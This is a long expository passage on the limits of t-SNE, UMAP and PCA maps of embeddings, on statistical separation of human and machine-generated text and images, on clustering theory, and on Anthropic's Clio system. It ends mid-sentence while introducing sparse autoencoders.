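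Suppose an item has three others at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5, and that 2σ² is 1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The perplexity is 1.9, so the item effectively has about two neighbours.

The probabilities need not be mutual, since a remote item may count a central one as its neighbour without the reverse being true. The program therefore averages the two directions and divides by the number of items n:

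Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

It then gives each item a position yᵢ on the plane and calculates a second set of probabilities from the map:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

where the sum covers all pairs of different items. This curve falls much more slowly than the exponential, which gives the crowded plane some room. To make a pair's similarity a hundredth of its maximum, the exponential exp(−d²) needs a distance of 2.1, while 1/(1 + d²) needs 9.9. Moderate distances in the full space can thus become wide gaps on the map.

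Finally, the program moves the points, a little at a time, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

This penalises separating neighbours more than wrongly putting points together. A pair with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.01, neighbours that the map has separated, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with P = 0.01 and Q = 0.1, which the map has wrongly put together, adds −0.02 and does harm only by leaving less probability for other pairs. There are usually many arrangements that no small movement of the points can improve, so the result depends on where the points start.

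UMAP, introduced in 2018, also starts from each item's nearest neighbours, 15 by default. De Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as systems of forces, in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, and they regard the other differences as minor. The stronger attraction makes clusters tighter and more distinct, so the clear separation between clusters on a UMAP map is partly a result of the method.

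### Counting lost neighbours

Neighbourhood preservation is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all items:

preservation = (1/n) Σ (number of shared neighbours of item i) / k

Suppose six points, A to F, are evenly spaced around a ring, and we flatten the ring onto a line by cutting it between F and A. With k = 2, each point's neighbours on the ring are the points on either side of it.

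| Point | Neighbours on the ring | Neighbours on the line | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B, F | B, C | 1/2 |
| B | A, C | A, C | 1 |
| C | B, D | B, D | 1 |
| D | C, E | C, E | 1 |
| E | D, F | D, F | 1 |
| F | E, A | E, D | 1/2 |

The average is 5/6, or 83%. Random positions would score k/(n − 1), which is 40% here but almost zero for a large collection.

A has lost F and gained C, and these errors are not equally serious. C was next in line on the ring, while F is now A's most distant point. Trustworthiness is a measure that looks at false neighbours like C and penalises each by how far down the original ranking it stood:

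trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k)

The sum covers all false neighbours, and r is a false neighbour's rank in the full space. C is tied for third-nearest to A, and D is tied for third-nearest to F, so trustworthiness is 1 − 2/30, or 0.93. The same formula applied to the missing neighbours, using their ranks on the map, gives 0.80, a measure usually called continuity. A map can therefore have a high trustworthiness score even when it separates points that are neighbours in the full space. It is also worth checking how a program defines trustworthiness, because *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) lists the term as another name for missing neighbours.

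### Half a million paragraphs

De Bodt and colleagues mapped about 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from one of Cohere's language models. They compared six methods. One of them, multidimensional scaling, tries to reproduce all distances. Two others, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, suit continuous shapes better than clusters.

| Method | Ten nearest neighbours kept | Correlation between full and map distances |
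| --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 0% | 0.32 |
| Multidimensional scaling | 0% | 0.63 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 1% | 0.18 |
| PHATE | 2% | 0.14 |
| t-SNE | 26% | 0.27 |
| UMAP | 8% | 0.23 |

The t-SNE map keeps 26% of the neighbours, which is high for a map with only two numbers per paragraph, since chance alone would keep about 0.002%. But on average, seven or eight of the ten paragraphs nearest to a given one on the t-SNE map are not among its ten nearest in the original embedding space. On the UMAP map, nine are not.

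The maps still score low when wider neighbourhoods are included. The review reports a score that averages over neighbourhoods of every size, with more weight on small ones, on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect map is 1. t-SNE gets 0.21 and UMAP 0.13. This score helps because counting only ten neighbours out of half a million may be too strict, since a paragraph about chess may have hundreds that are almost equally good.

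Even so, both maps had many clusters with a recognisable topic, such as video games or mathematics, and t-SNE separated individual countries within a larger group about countries. A map can apparently group points by topic without preserving their exact neighbours. The colours in the published pictures are weaker evidence, because an algorithm found the coloured groups on the UMAP map and a language model then named them. Groups found this way are bound to look tidy on that map, and the review warns against using them for further analysis.

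Text also seems to be harder to map than some other data. For the mouse cells, t-SNE kept 46% of the neighbours and UMAP kept 25%. Distances on the PCA map of the same cells had a 0.92 correlation with the original distances.

PCA loses many of an embedding's nearest neighbours long before it reaches two dimensions. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) tracked the ten nearest neighbours of 872 sentences in MiniLM, a small text embedding model with 384 coordinates. On average, 72% of the neighbours remained with 256 components and 38% with 32. Skip-gram word vectors kept 28% of their neighbours when cut from 200 components to 32. Text embeddings can lose half their coordinates with little effect on average search or classification scores, but their nearest neighbours evidently change more.

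The damage was uneven. At 32 components, the share of neighbours kept varied from word to word with a standard deviation of about 20 points. It tended to be higher for items that lay mostly within the components kept, measured by

|P(x − x̄)|² / |x − x̄|²

where x̄ is the average embedding and P keeps only the chosen components. Neighbours also survived better when they were clearly closer than the next twenty items. Both tendencies appeared in all eight combinations of model and method tested, though some of the correlations were weak. A PCA map could use the formula to shade each point, so that readers would see which positions deserve the least trust.

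### The dispute in biology

Biologists, who use these maps to sort cells into types, have argued about them for years. According to *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025), Chari and Pachter showed in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP maps of cells were highly distorted and often misrepresented both neighbourhoods and clusters, and concluded that the methods were unreliable even for exploring data. The statistician Rafael Irizarry made a related complaint in the title of a blog post, *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024), although in the post he calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration.

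Defenders such as Lause and colleagues (2024) stress that the maps are useful in practice. De Bodt and colleagues, whose group includes the original UMAP paper's first author, argue that most distances in high-dimensional data are nearly the same, so there is little point in reproducing them on a plane. They add that clustering, which attracts less criticism, discards even more information because it replaces each item's position with the name of a group.

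The argument about distances is a good defence of t-SNE, which was never designed to preserve them, but it doesn't address the complaint about neighbourhoods, which these methods are supposed to preserve. The comparison with clustering is fair, but readers may be tempted to measure the space between groups on a map, which they wouldn't do with a list of groups.

### Do the clusters exist?

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that an early phase of t-SNE pulls together the points of each well-separated cluster in the data. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) pointed out that the clusters might still overlap on the map, and later proofs ruled this out for sufficiently well-separated data. These proofs don't establish that clusters on a map imply clusters in the data, which is what a reader of the map needs to know.

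Bergam and colleagues proved that you can't infer the strength of the clusters from the map. Their proof relies on the fact that adding the same number to every squared distance leaves the probabilities in the first formula unchanged. In the example with squared distances of 1, 2 and 5, adding 10 to each multiplies every exponential by e⁻¹⁰. This factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities are still 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the map can't change either. But the farthest item, which was 2.2 times as distant as the nearest, is now only 1.17 times as distant.

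The silhouette score measures how distinct clusters are. For one item it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to its own cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes them to 10.05 and 10.77, and the score falls to 0.07. A t-SNE map of the altered data would look just as clustered as before. Bergam and colleagues did this with measurements of 2,638 real cells and got an "impostor" dataset with almost no separation and essentially the same map.

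They also proved that t-SNE can produce any of its possible maps from points that are almost equally far apart. In a demonstration with 200 such points, changing the squared distances by no more than about 1% produced strikingly different pictures. These changes were designed to deceive, and ordinary data would rarely contain them by accident. But distances between embeddings with many coordinates are often nearly equal, and that is when small differences matter most. Compressing the data with PCA first, a common precaution, did not remove the problem.

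The same property is useful when the data are noisy. Independent noise in a thousand coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can still show the underlying clusters. The map cleans up the data if the added distance is noise but exaggerates the clusters if it is a real difference between the items, and readers can't tell which from the map alone. The impostor also keeps the order of all the distances, so the result isn't evidence against using a map to see which items are near each other.

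A single point can also distort a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point in the middle of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster are typically √4,000, or about 63, apart, but each is only about √2,000, or 45, from the cluster's centre. Unless the clusters are far apart, the middle of the whole dataset is not much farther away than the cluster's centre, so the new point becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. No point in a plane can be the nearest neighbour of so many others. The added point hardly changed the PCA map. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single point, although several such points changed its clusters too.

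The effect is weaker in real text but still present. When Bergam and colleagues added 220 points of this kind to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map halved. They added the points deliberately, but this could conceivably happen by accident, since boilerplate text might have embeddings close to the average.

By contrast, 1,100 points added far from all the articles left the map's clusters intact, because t-SNE placed them among the other points. The method assigns neighbours to every item, however remote, and has to place the item near them. Bergam and colleagues proved that this limits how isolated any point can appear. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones separate.

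### Drawing the same map again

UMAP involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different pictures. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) had this problem in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, where they used UMAP to see whether the output vectors of attention layers in the language model LLaMA-7B differed from those of its feed-forward layers. They fitted UMAP to a random 100,000 vectors and then used the fitted map to place another 500,000.

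In three of the six maps Ning and colleagues published, a few stray points took up so much of the picture that the rest shrank, in one case to a small clump. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made this happen nearly every time, and a day of adjusting the settings didn't fix it. They traced some of the stray points in one map. One came from the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in a recipe, and others came from vertical bars in a different text. The full stop and one of the bars had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, but UMAP drew them almost on top of each other, so a reader would have thought they were very similar.

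The pattern that Ning and colleagues were looking for was much more stable. Attention and feed-forward outputs occupied separate regions in every run, for both LLaMA and GPT-2. PCA also separated them, which is a good reason to believe the separation is real, because PCA has no random element and distorts the data in a different way. Repeated runs alone are a weaker check. They can reveal effects of the starting position, but the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe comes from the formula itself and would appear in every run.

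### What to read off a map

In *The UMAP Isn't the Territory* (2026), a guide for general readers, Michela Tjan recommends using t-SNE and UMAP maps to see which items are near each other, and warns against drawing conclusions from the size of clusters or the distances between them. The table combines this advice with the results above.

| What one sees | On a PCA map | On a t-SNE or UMAP map |
| --- | --- | --- |
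| Two points close together | They may be far apart on other components | The best cue, but often wrong for any one pair |
| Two points far apart | They really are at least that far apart | They may still be close neighbours |
| A large or loose cluster | It varies a lot along these two components | No reliable meaning |
| A wide gap between clusters | A real difference | No guide to how different the clusters are |
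| A point on its own | Really distant from the others | May be an artefact, and real outliers may be hidden |
| Position along an axis | A score on that component | No meaning, because one can turn the map freely |

The row on isolated points is open to dispute. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed earlier evaluations and listed finding outliers, neighbours and clusters among the tasks that suit these two methods. Their definition of finding outliers includes deciding whether a point on the edge of a cluster belongs to it, which is a question about neighbours. For outliers like fraud, which lie far from all other points, the proof and experiments of Bergam and colleagues are more relevant.

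### What readers do with maps

Jeon and colleagues also examined 136 papers that present tools or methods for visual data analysis. They report that researchers commonly use t-SNE and UMAP for unsuitable tasks, such as judging how different two clusters are. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of mapping method. Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps. Several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", meaning that reviewers would accept them without question. After also talking to eight specialists, Jeon and colleagues concluded that most users know too little about the methods and that warnings in academic papers have not helped.

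Use of t-SNE and UMAP may be less common outside this field. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used simple projections such as PCA much more often. But they frequently used maps to confirm ideas as well as to look for them, which can lead to spurious conclusions with any method.

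Reviews of papers show only what authors wrote, and few experiments have tested what readers conclude from the maps. According to Jeon and colleagues, a user study by Xia and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP were the most effective methods for spotting clusters but were less effective for comparing densities or distances, much as the mathematics predicts. De Bodt and colleagues mention other studies in which people tended to ignore what a method was designed to preserve and preferred eye-catching maps. Clear separation between classes helped make a map eye-catching. If users choose maps this way, they will tend to pick the one that most exaggerates that separation.

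Verbal explanations of a map may not correct its distortions. *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (Liu, North and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system in which GPT-4o describes the clusters, outliers and in-between documents on a map. In a controlled study, people found its explanations more helpful than ones that covered only the documents' content. This finding reflects their opinions, however, and CAPE explains the layout as drawn, without assuming that documents close together on the map are similar in the full embedding space. If a document lies between two clusters only because of a distortion, a fluent account of how it links the two topics would make the error more convincing.

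### Maps as a source of questions

The best defence of maps is that they suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other methods. De Bodt and colleagues compare maps to microscopes and give examples from their own work. In a map of biomedical abstracts, for instance, they noticed clusters of retracted papers that nobody had thought to look for. Maps have also revealed duplicated samples and wrong labels. A map needn't be accurate everywhere for this purpose, because a true lead may be valuable enough to justify spending an afternoon checking each false one.

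The defence of these maps holds only if somebody checks them. De Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several methods and settings, and never running a clustering program on the two-dimensional positions. When a map matters to an argument, they advise reporting a measure of its accuracy, such as the share of neighbours it preserves. They also recommend removing the numbers from the axes of t-SNE and UMAP maps, because people tend to take measurements when they see tick marks.

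Suppose a map of customer complaints shows two separate clusters. An analyst can rerun the mapping method with different random seeds to see whether the split depends on the starting position. The analyst should then calculate the silhouette score of the two clusters in the full embeddings, preferably with complaints that were not used to draw the map. If the score is close to zero, the mapping method produced most of the visible gap. Someone still has to read a sample from each cluster to find out how the complaints differ.

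Software can display the error alongside the map. LayerFlow, a tool by Sevastjanova and colleagues, maps a language model's representations of words at successive layers. It finds clusters both on the map and in the full space, so users can see where they differ. It also draws lines from a word to its true nearest neighbours and can colour each point by how well it is placed. A long line means the map has separated a word from a near neighbour, as happened to A and F in the ring example.

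Another approach is to alter the embeddings before mapping them, so that the map shows the intended groups. *InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for searches that combine a picture with a text request, such as a photograph of a green apple with the words "a red apple". The search uses CLIP embeddings, which on an ordinary UMAP map tend to group images by artistic style instead of by subject. The tool therefore passes the embeddings through three filters before drawing the map. One uses PCA to keep the dimensions that best distinguish subjects, another pulls each image towards a typical example of its class, and the last uses independent component analysis to separate subject from style.

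The filtered map has clearer classes, but pulling images towards their class would have this effect whatever CLIP had learned. If two classes have centres 2 apart and each image is typically 2 from its own centre, moving every image halfway to its centre halves the spread and leaves the centres where they were. The map therefore reflects the labels as well as the embeddings. The search still ranks images by their original CLIP embeddings, which include style, so the filtered map may leave out the information that explains why the search returned a cartoon.

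Dravilas and colleagues say that the filters are a heuristic and that users shouldn't take distances on the map literally. They tested the tool on eight students, who had five minutes to find a particular image. Three succeeded with a basic version and seven with the full one, and the average time fell from 277 to 133 seconds. But the full version added several other aids, and most of the students found its suggestions for rewording the request the most helpful. The students used the map mainly to see how the system groups images. One said it "explains the structure, but I cannot use it quickly".

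## Embeddings used to explain the outputs of generative models

An analyst can compare the outputs of generative models with one another or with human work by embedding them all with a second model, looking for groups or directions among the embeddings, and then putting the pattern into words. Anyone can repeat the first two steps and get the same result. In the last step, a person or a language model has to propose an explanation, and showing why two groups differ is much harder than showing that they do.

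### Separating real from generated

Vargas and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Falcon 40B each answer 11,704 Stack Exchange questions that the site's users had also answered. They also had Llama 2 write abstracts for the titles of real scientific papers. For images, they compared photographs with the output of eight generators, including Midjourney and two versions of Stable Diffusion, using embeddings from a version of CLIP made by Apple.

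They analysed the embeddings in two ways. PCA takes no account of where an item came from. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from labelled examples and looks for the direction u that best separates two groups:

maximise (u · m₁ − u · m₂)² / (variance along u within the groups)

where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' averages. Suppose texts spread out along one coordinate according to their subject, with a standard deviation of 10, while human and generated texts differ by 2 on another coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. PCA picks the subject coordinate because its variance is about a hundred times larger. LDA picks the other one, on which the two groups don't overlap.

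With 4,096 coordinates, a linear rule could perfectly separate even two random halves of 2,000 abstracts. The table therefore shows accuracy on items not used to fit the rule, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Comparison | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange answers, people and Llama 2 | 99.7% |
| Stack Exchange answers, people and Falcon | 98.2% |
| Abstracts in five fields, real and Llama 2 | 99.9% |
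| Photographs and each of eight image generators | 99.8% to 100% |
| Cat photographs and DDPM | 92.7% |
| Stack Exchange answers, Llama 2 and Mixtral | 87.1% |
| United Nations texts, human and machine translations | 54% to 57% |

According to the paper's summary, real and generated data can be separated with over 98% accuracy when the generator is relatively unconstrained. Its tables contain one exception, DDPM, an early image generator trained only on the cat photographs that the researchers compared its images with.

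The method failed on the United Nations translations, most of which are one sentence or shorter. Vargas and colleagues suggest that translators have few chances to make mistakes or show a style in such short texts. Another of their results supports this, as LDA distinguished the translation programs NLLB and Opus with 94.5% accuracy on German sports articles but only 51.4% on the United Nations texts.

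### Differences between collections

A classifier that separates real from generated items may be responding to some other difference between the two collections. Vargas and colleagues found, for example, that two public collections of real cat photographs separated clearly along the first principal component. They compare this to batch effects in biology, where repeated trials of the same experiment give different measurements, and mention cameras, pixel counts and processing as possible causes.

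Such effects may also have helped separate some of the generated cats from the photographs. The photographs from one collection were 256 pixels square, while the generated images kept their original sizes. Before computing the embeddings, the researchers cropped images that were too large for the embedding model and put a black border around those that were too small. Images from two newer generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Open-Dalle, separated perfectly from the photographs and DDPM images taken together, but the cropping and borders could explain part of that difference. The test with eight generators resized its images instead, so it doesn't have this particular problem.

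The result also depends on the model that computes the embeddings. LDA assigned Stack Exchange answers to the correct one of four sources 90.7% of the time with Mistral 7B's embeddings, but only 68.4% of the time with those of E5-large, a dedicated text embedding model. So if a method fails to separate two groups, the reason may be only that the chosen embeddings don't capture the difference.

### Three explanations for one component

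To explain the differences in words, Vargas and colleagues used regression. They took a principal component, picked a property that a text either has or lacks, and calculated R², the share of the variation along the component that the property accounts for. For real and generated economics abstracts, they reported three properties for the first component:

| Property of the abstract | R² |
| --- | --- |
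| It is real rather than generated | 0.82 |
| It has fewer than 1,500 characters | 0.57 |
| It contains "innovation", "valuable", "insight" or one of three similar words | 0.54 |

The three shares add up to 1.93, so they must largely describe the same variation. The paper acknowledges that the shift could be due either to Llama 2's tendency to stress broader implications or to the greater length of its abstracts.

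Either property could even fit this well without affecting the embedding at all. If a property is related to the component only because it tends to go with the abstract's origin, then

r(property, component) = r(property, origin) × r(origin, component)

where r is a correlation, the square root of R² apart from its sign. Suppose that 95% of the real abstracts are short but only 9% of the generated ones, with two generated abstracts for every real one. The correlation between shortness and origin is then 0.84. Multiplying by the 0.90 between origin and component gives 0.76, and squaring that gives an R² of 0.57, exactly the published figure.

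PCA gave each abstract a position but no description in words. The researchers chose the six words and the cut-off of 1,500 characters, and they used other lists for other experiments. For abstracts in five fields, the list was "significant", "important" and "valuable" (R² = 0.47). For Stack Exchange, it was a set of helpful phrases such as "worth mentioning" and "in conclusion" (R² = 0.29 along the LDA direction). These choices are sensible, but a different researcher might have tried sentence length or the number of adjectives and found an equally good fit. Some researchers instead take their candidate labels from sparse autoencoders, so the labels depend less on what a person happens to think of.

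The prompts are another possible explanation. One of the two prompts for the economics abstracts told Llama 2 to describe how the paper "fits into the big picture" of its field, so the model may have discussed implications partly because of that instruction. But favoured words still tracked the difference in the five fields, where the prompt had no such instruction, so the prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

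One way to choose between such explanations is to check whether, among the generated abstracts alone, the longer ones lie further along the component. A better way is to edit the texts and see how far their embeddings move. Length explains most of the shift if shortening the generated abstracts moves their embeddings most of the way towards those of the real ones. If removing the favoured words hardly moves the embeddings, those words accompany the shift but contribute little to it.

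The top components often reflect something other than origin. In the five-field collection, the first three corresponded to physics, computer science and biology, and the fourth to origin, with an R² of 0.79, so a map of the first two would not have shown it. When the researchers mixed a few Llama 2 answers among human ones on Stack Exchange, the Llama 2 answers were hard to tell apart on the top components but stood out on the 11th and 20th.

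### Newer generators

The language models that Vargas and colleagues tested are several generations old, but newer work supports their main result for text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined the internal vectors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it processed Wikipedia text written by people and by machines. The vectors for the two kinds of text overlapped in the first layer, but by the sixth they were clearly separated along the first two principal components. Linear classifiers did better than more complicated ones. A linear classifier came close to its best performance with fewer than 100 examples, and the directions it found in different collections of text were closely aligned.

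Quaremba and colleagues also found that machine text varies along fewer directions than human text, and offer this as a plausible reason why a linear rule works. This can't be sufficient, because if the machine texts formed a small cloud in the middle of a larger human one, no straight line or plane could separate the two. The centres of the clouds must also differ, and the narrower spread doesn't explain why they do.

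Machine-written text is still harder to detect when the task constrains the writing, as in summaries. Quaremba and colleagues ran an existing detector, Binoculars, for comparison. It scored a machine-written Reddit post higher than a human-written one 94% of the time, but for summaries this fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used much newer generators, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Students wrote German chat messages, and the two models wrote messages on the same topics, sometimes imitating a particular student. Laubrock cut every message to 25 words. Linear classifiers on language models' internal vectors still separated human from AI messages well, so shortness alone can't explain the failure on the United Nations texts. Another difference between the two kinds of text is that a translator has much less choice about what to write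 than someone composing a chat message.

Two of Laubrock's other results limit what the separation shows. Classifiers based on words and short word sequences also worked well, so finding the difference doesn't require embeddings, and word counts are easier to read. The direction also seems to depend on the kind of text. A classifier trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. This conflicts with the shared direction that Quaremba and colleagues found, so researchers may need to check a direction named "written by AI" on each new kind of text.

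A classifier trained on embeddings may need checking for each new generator. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained classifiers on MiniLM embeddings. One trained on Llama 2's answers ranked a Llama 2 answer as more likely to be machine-written than a human answer 99% of the time, but only 82% of the time when the answer came from Llama 3.1.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used only measurable features of style, not embeddings. A linear classifier was over 90% accurate for every generator except GPT-OSS 120B, where its accuracy was 79%. Researchers can therefore explain the outputs of most generators in terms of style, and test those explanations directly by counting the features.

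For images there is less new evidence, apart from the 2026 study of paintings in CLIP's space.

### A simulated forum

Researchers can also use embeddings to judge whether generated text resembles real text. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) had the language model Dolphin Mistral 24B play the users of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They ran the simulation 30 times for 30 simulated days and used MiniLM embeddings to compare the results with real posts.

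By some measures, the simulated discussions closely matched the real ones. Discussions were grouped into topics, and a simulated topic counted as covered if its average embedding had a cosine of at least 0.5 with that of a real topic; 99.6% of simulated topics met this threshold. The average cosine with the nearest real counterpart was 0.61 for simulated posts and 0.57 for simulated comments.

These measures show whether simulated discussions have real counterparts, but not the reverse. A simulation in which everyone talked about Linux would also get full coverage. Each simulation had about 24 topics, while the sample of real discussions had 140, so the simulations may have missed much of the real forum. The researchers had also given the agents technological interests and links that real users had shared, which makes agreement on topics less surprising. To interpret the cosine of 0.57, one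 would need to know how close a real comment typically is to the nearest other real comment.

The results looked less favourable on a t-SNE map. Even in the best-matching run, many simulated comments formed compact clusters around the edges of the real ones. Because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, a classifier trained on the full embeddings would be a useful check.

Tomašević and colleagues found the most striking difference with a separate program that scores toxic language. Simulated opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were slightly less toxic than real comments. The embeddings didn't reveal this difference. A post can be much ruder than its nearest neighbour even when both are about the same subject.

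They then changed the simulation to look for a cause. In a separate set of shorter runs, giving the agents neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%, while removing only their political leanings made little difference. The agents' descriptions therefore contributed to the toxicity, which comparing finished texts could not have established.

### When to trust a cluster

Many analysts divide embeddings into groups, usually with k-means, and then name the groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the program places that many centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The program returns the requested number of groups even if the points are evenly spread.

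Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, asks when such groups mean something. The analysis assumes that each document draws its words from a mixture of topics. If a document devotes a share θ₁ to topic 1, θ₂ to topic 2 and so on, the expected average of its word embeddings is

μ = θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + … + θ_K c_K

where c₁ is the average word embedding for topic 1, and so on for all K topics. Suppose the "manufacturing" topic is at (1, 0) and the "universities" topic at (0, 1). A description that is 70% about manufacturing and 30% about universities is then at (0.7, 0.3). Under further conditions, including that the embeddings reflect how often words occur together and have at least K − 1 coordinates, different mixtures always have different positions. A group of nearby documents is then a group with similar mixtures.

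Showing that the groups are distinct types takes more. Freyaldenhoven proves that a division into types is stable under k-means if each document's distance from its type is at most a quarter of the smallest distance between any two types. Suppose one type of city is 80% manufacturing and the other 20%. These types are 0.85 apart, so every document must be within 0.21 of one of them. A city that is 70% manufacturing meets this condition because it is 0.14 from the nearest type, but a city that is 60% manufacturing is 0.28 away and does not. Even when all documents meet the condition, the theorem guarantees only that k-means would keep the correct division once it had found it.

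To apply the theory, Freyaldenhoven had Claude Opus 4.8 write about 500 words on the economy of each of 363 American metropolitan areas, then sorted the descriptions into five groups using five kinds of embedding. Every kind of embedding gave recognisable groups, such as energy regions, university and government towns, and places that had lost their industry. But the descriptions didn't meet the separation condition, and between 77% and 90% of the variation in the embeddings was within groups. Freyaldenhoven therefore claims only to have found sets of places with similar descriptions, not five natural kinds of city. One of the embeddings came from an OpenAI transformer, which the theory doesn't cover.

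After k-means formed the groups, another language model, Claude Opus 5, named them. None of the statistics used these names, so the statistics can't confirm that the names are accurate.

Freyaldenhoven tested the groups themselves against outside data by estimating how employment in each city responds to a shock over ten years, then measuring how much of the variation between cities the groups explained. Groups based on text explained 19% to 28%, compared with 17% for groups based on industry, education and population in 1970. Random groups of the same sizes would explain about 1%. Something in the descriptions is evidently related to how local employment responds to shocks.

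It is less clear what that something is. The prompt asked for the development of the labour market from 1979 to 2019, and the employment data run from 1969 to 2019, so Claude may have been describing the changes that the groups were supposed to explain, as Freyaldenhoven acknowledges. Using social and economic data from 2000 instead of 1970 improved the comparison groups by about 20% relative to random ones, a smaller advantage than most of the text-based groups had. But this comparison may understate the problem, because a written history of a city's labour market could contain far more information about its employment than a census table does. The test also used the same data to fit and evaluate the employment model, so it doesn't show that the groups would improve forecasts.

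The prompt also instructed Claude to write a description even when uncertain and to stress what made each place unusual. If Claude fell back on a regional stereotype for a small city, that city would be grouped with others described the same way. The groups are primarily groups of Claude's descriptions, and only the employment data connect them to the cities.

### Clio, a system in use

Anthropic uses a similar method to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that lets analysts see broad patterns without reading conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation by answering a question such as what the user asked for. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, and k-means groups them, often into thousands of clusters. A language model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.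 Finally, the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy and on a two-dimensional map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

The language model, not the embedding coordinates, produces the text that people read. The embeddings determine which conversations the model describes together. Those groupings also depend on the question used for the summaries, since asking about a user's prompting style would produce different neighbours from asking about the topic. As in the study of cities, the clusters needn't be natural types. Tamkin and colleagues say that conversations form a continuous range rather than well-separated groups, but that k-means still works surprisingly well for finding neighbourhoods.

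They checked each stage by hand and the whole system on artificial conversations:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Summaries that accurately reflect the conversation (200 reviewed) | 96% |
| Conversations that don't clearly belong in their cluster (5,904 assignments reviewed) | 3% on average |
| Accurate cluster titles, ordinary conversations | 99% |
| Accurate cluster titles, conversations flagged as possibly harmful | 96% |
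| Artificial conversations placed in the correct one of 20 categories | 94% |
| Artificial harmful conversations placed in the correct one of 18 categories | 84% |

The 94% accuracy compares with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested. These are strong results, and few of the other studies check their labels so thoroughly. But the researchers gave Clio the correct list of broad categories and had it sort its own small clusters into them, so the test shows that the clusters rarely mix categories, not that Clio would have produced the same categories without the list. When Clio generated its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

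Claude also wrote the artificial conversations, from a list of topics, and they may be tidier than real ones. In the manual review, the most common fault in the summaries was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations that covered several topics.

A cluster can have more than one accurate title. The reviewers checked whether a title fitted its cluster, not whether it named the reason the conversations were grouped together. A cluster called "help with job applications" might equally well be called "editing short formal documents", so an analyst who wants to know how many people use Claude to look for work would need to read or classify conversations with that question in mind.

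Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as a source of leads. They say that one of the system's fundamental limits is that it can't determine users' intentions, and warn that a missing cluster doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many different accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, and the cluster couldn't show whether the accounts were working together. Anthropic's staff investigated, concluded that they were, and removed the accounts.

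## Vectors rebuilt so that people can read them

Clio's readable descriptions come from a language model, not from its embeddings. Other researchers have tried to make the vectors themselves readable. Some rewrite an embedding as a much longer list of numbers whose entries are easier to name. Others replace its coordinates with answers to written questions, or train a model to describe it in sentences. Each method adds something that can misrepresent the original embedding.

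### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that copies vectors by way of a longer list. Its encoder turns an embedding x into the list f, and its decoder turns f into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are tables of learned numbers, and a and b are learned offsets. Each column of D is a direction in the embedding space, so the decoder adds up directions in the amounts given by f. Training minimises

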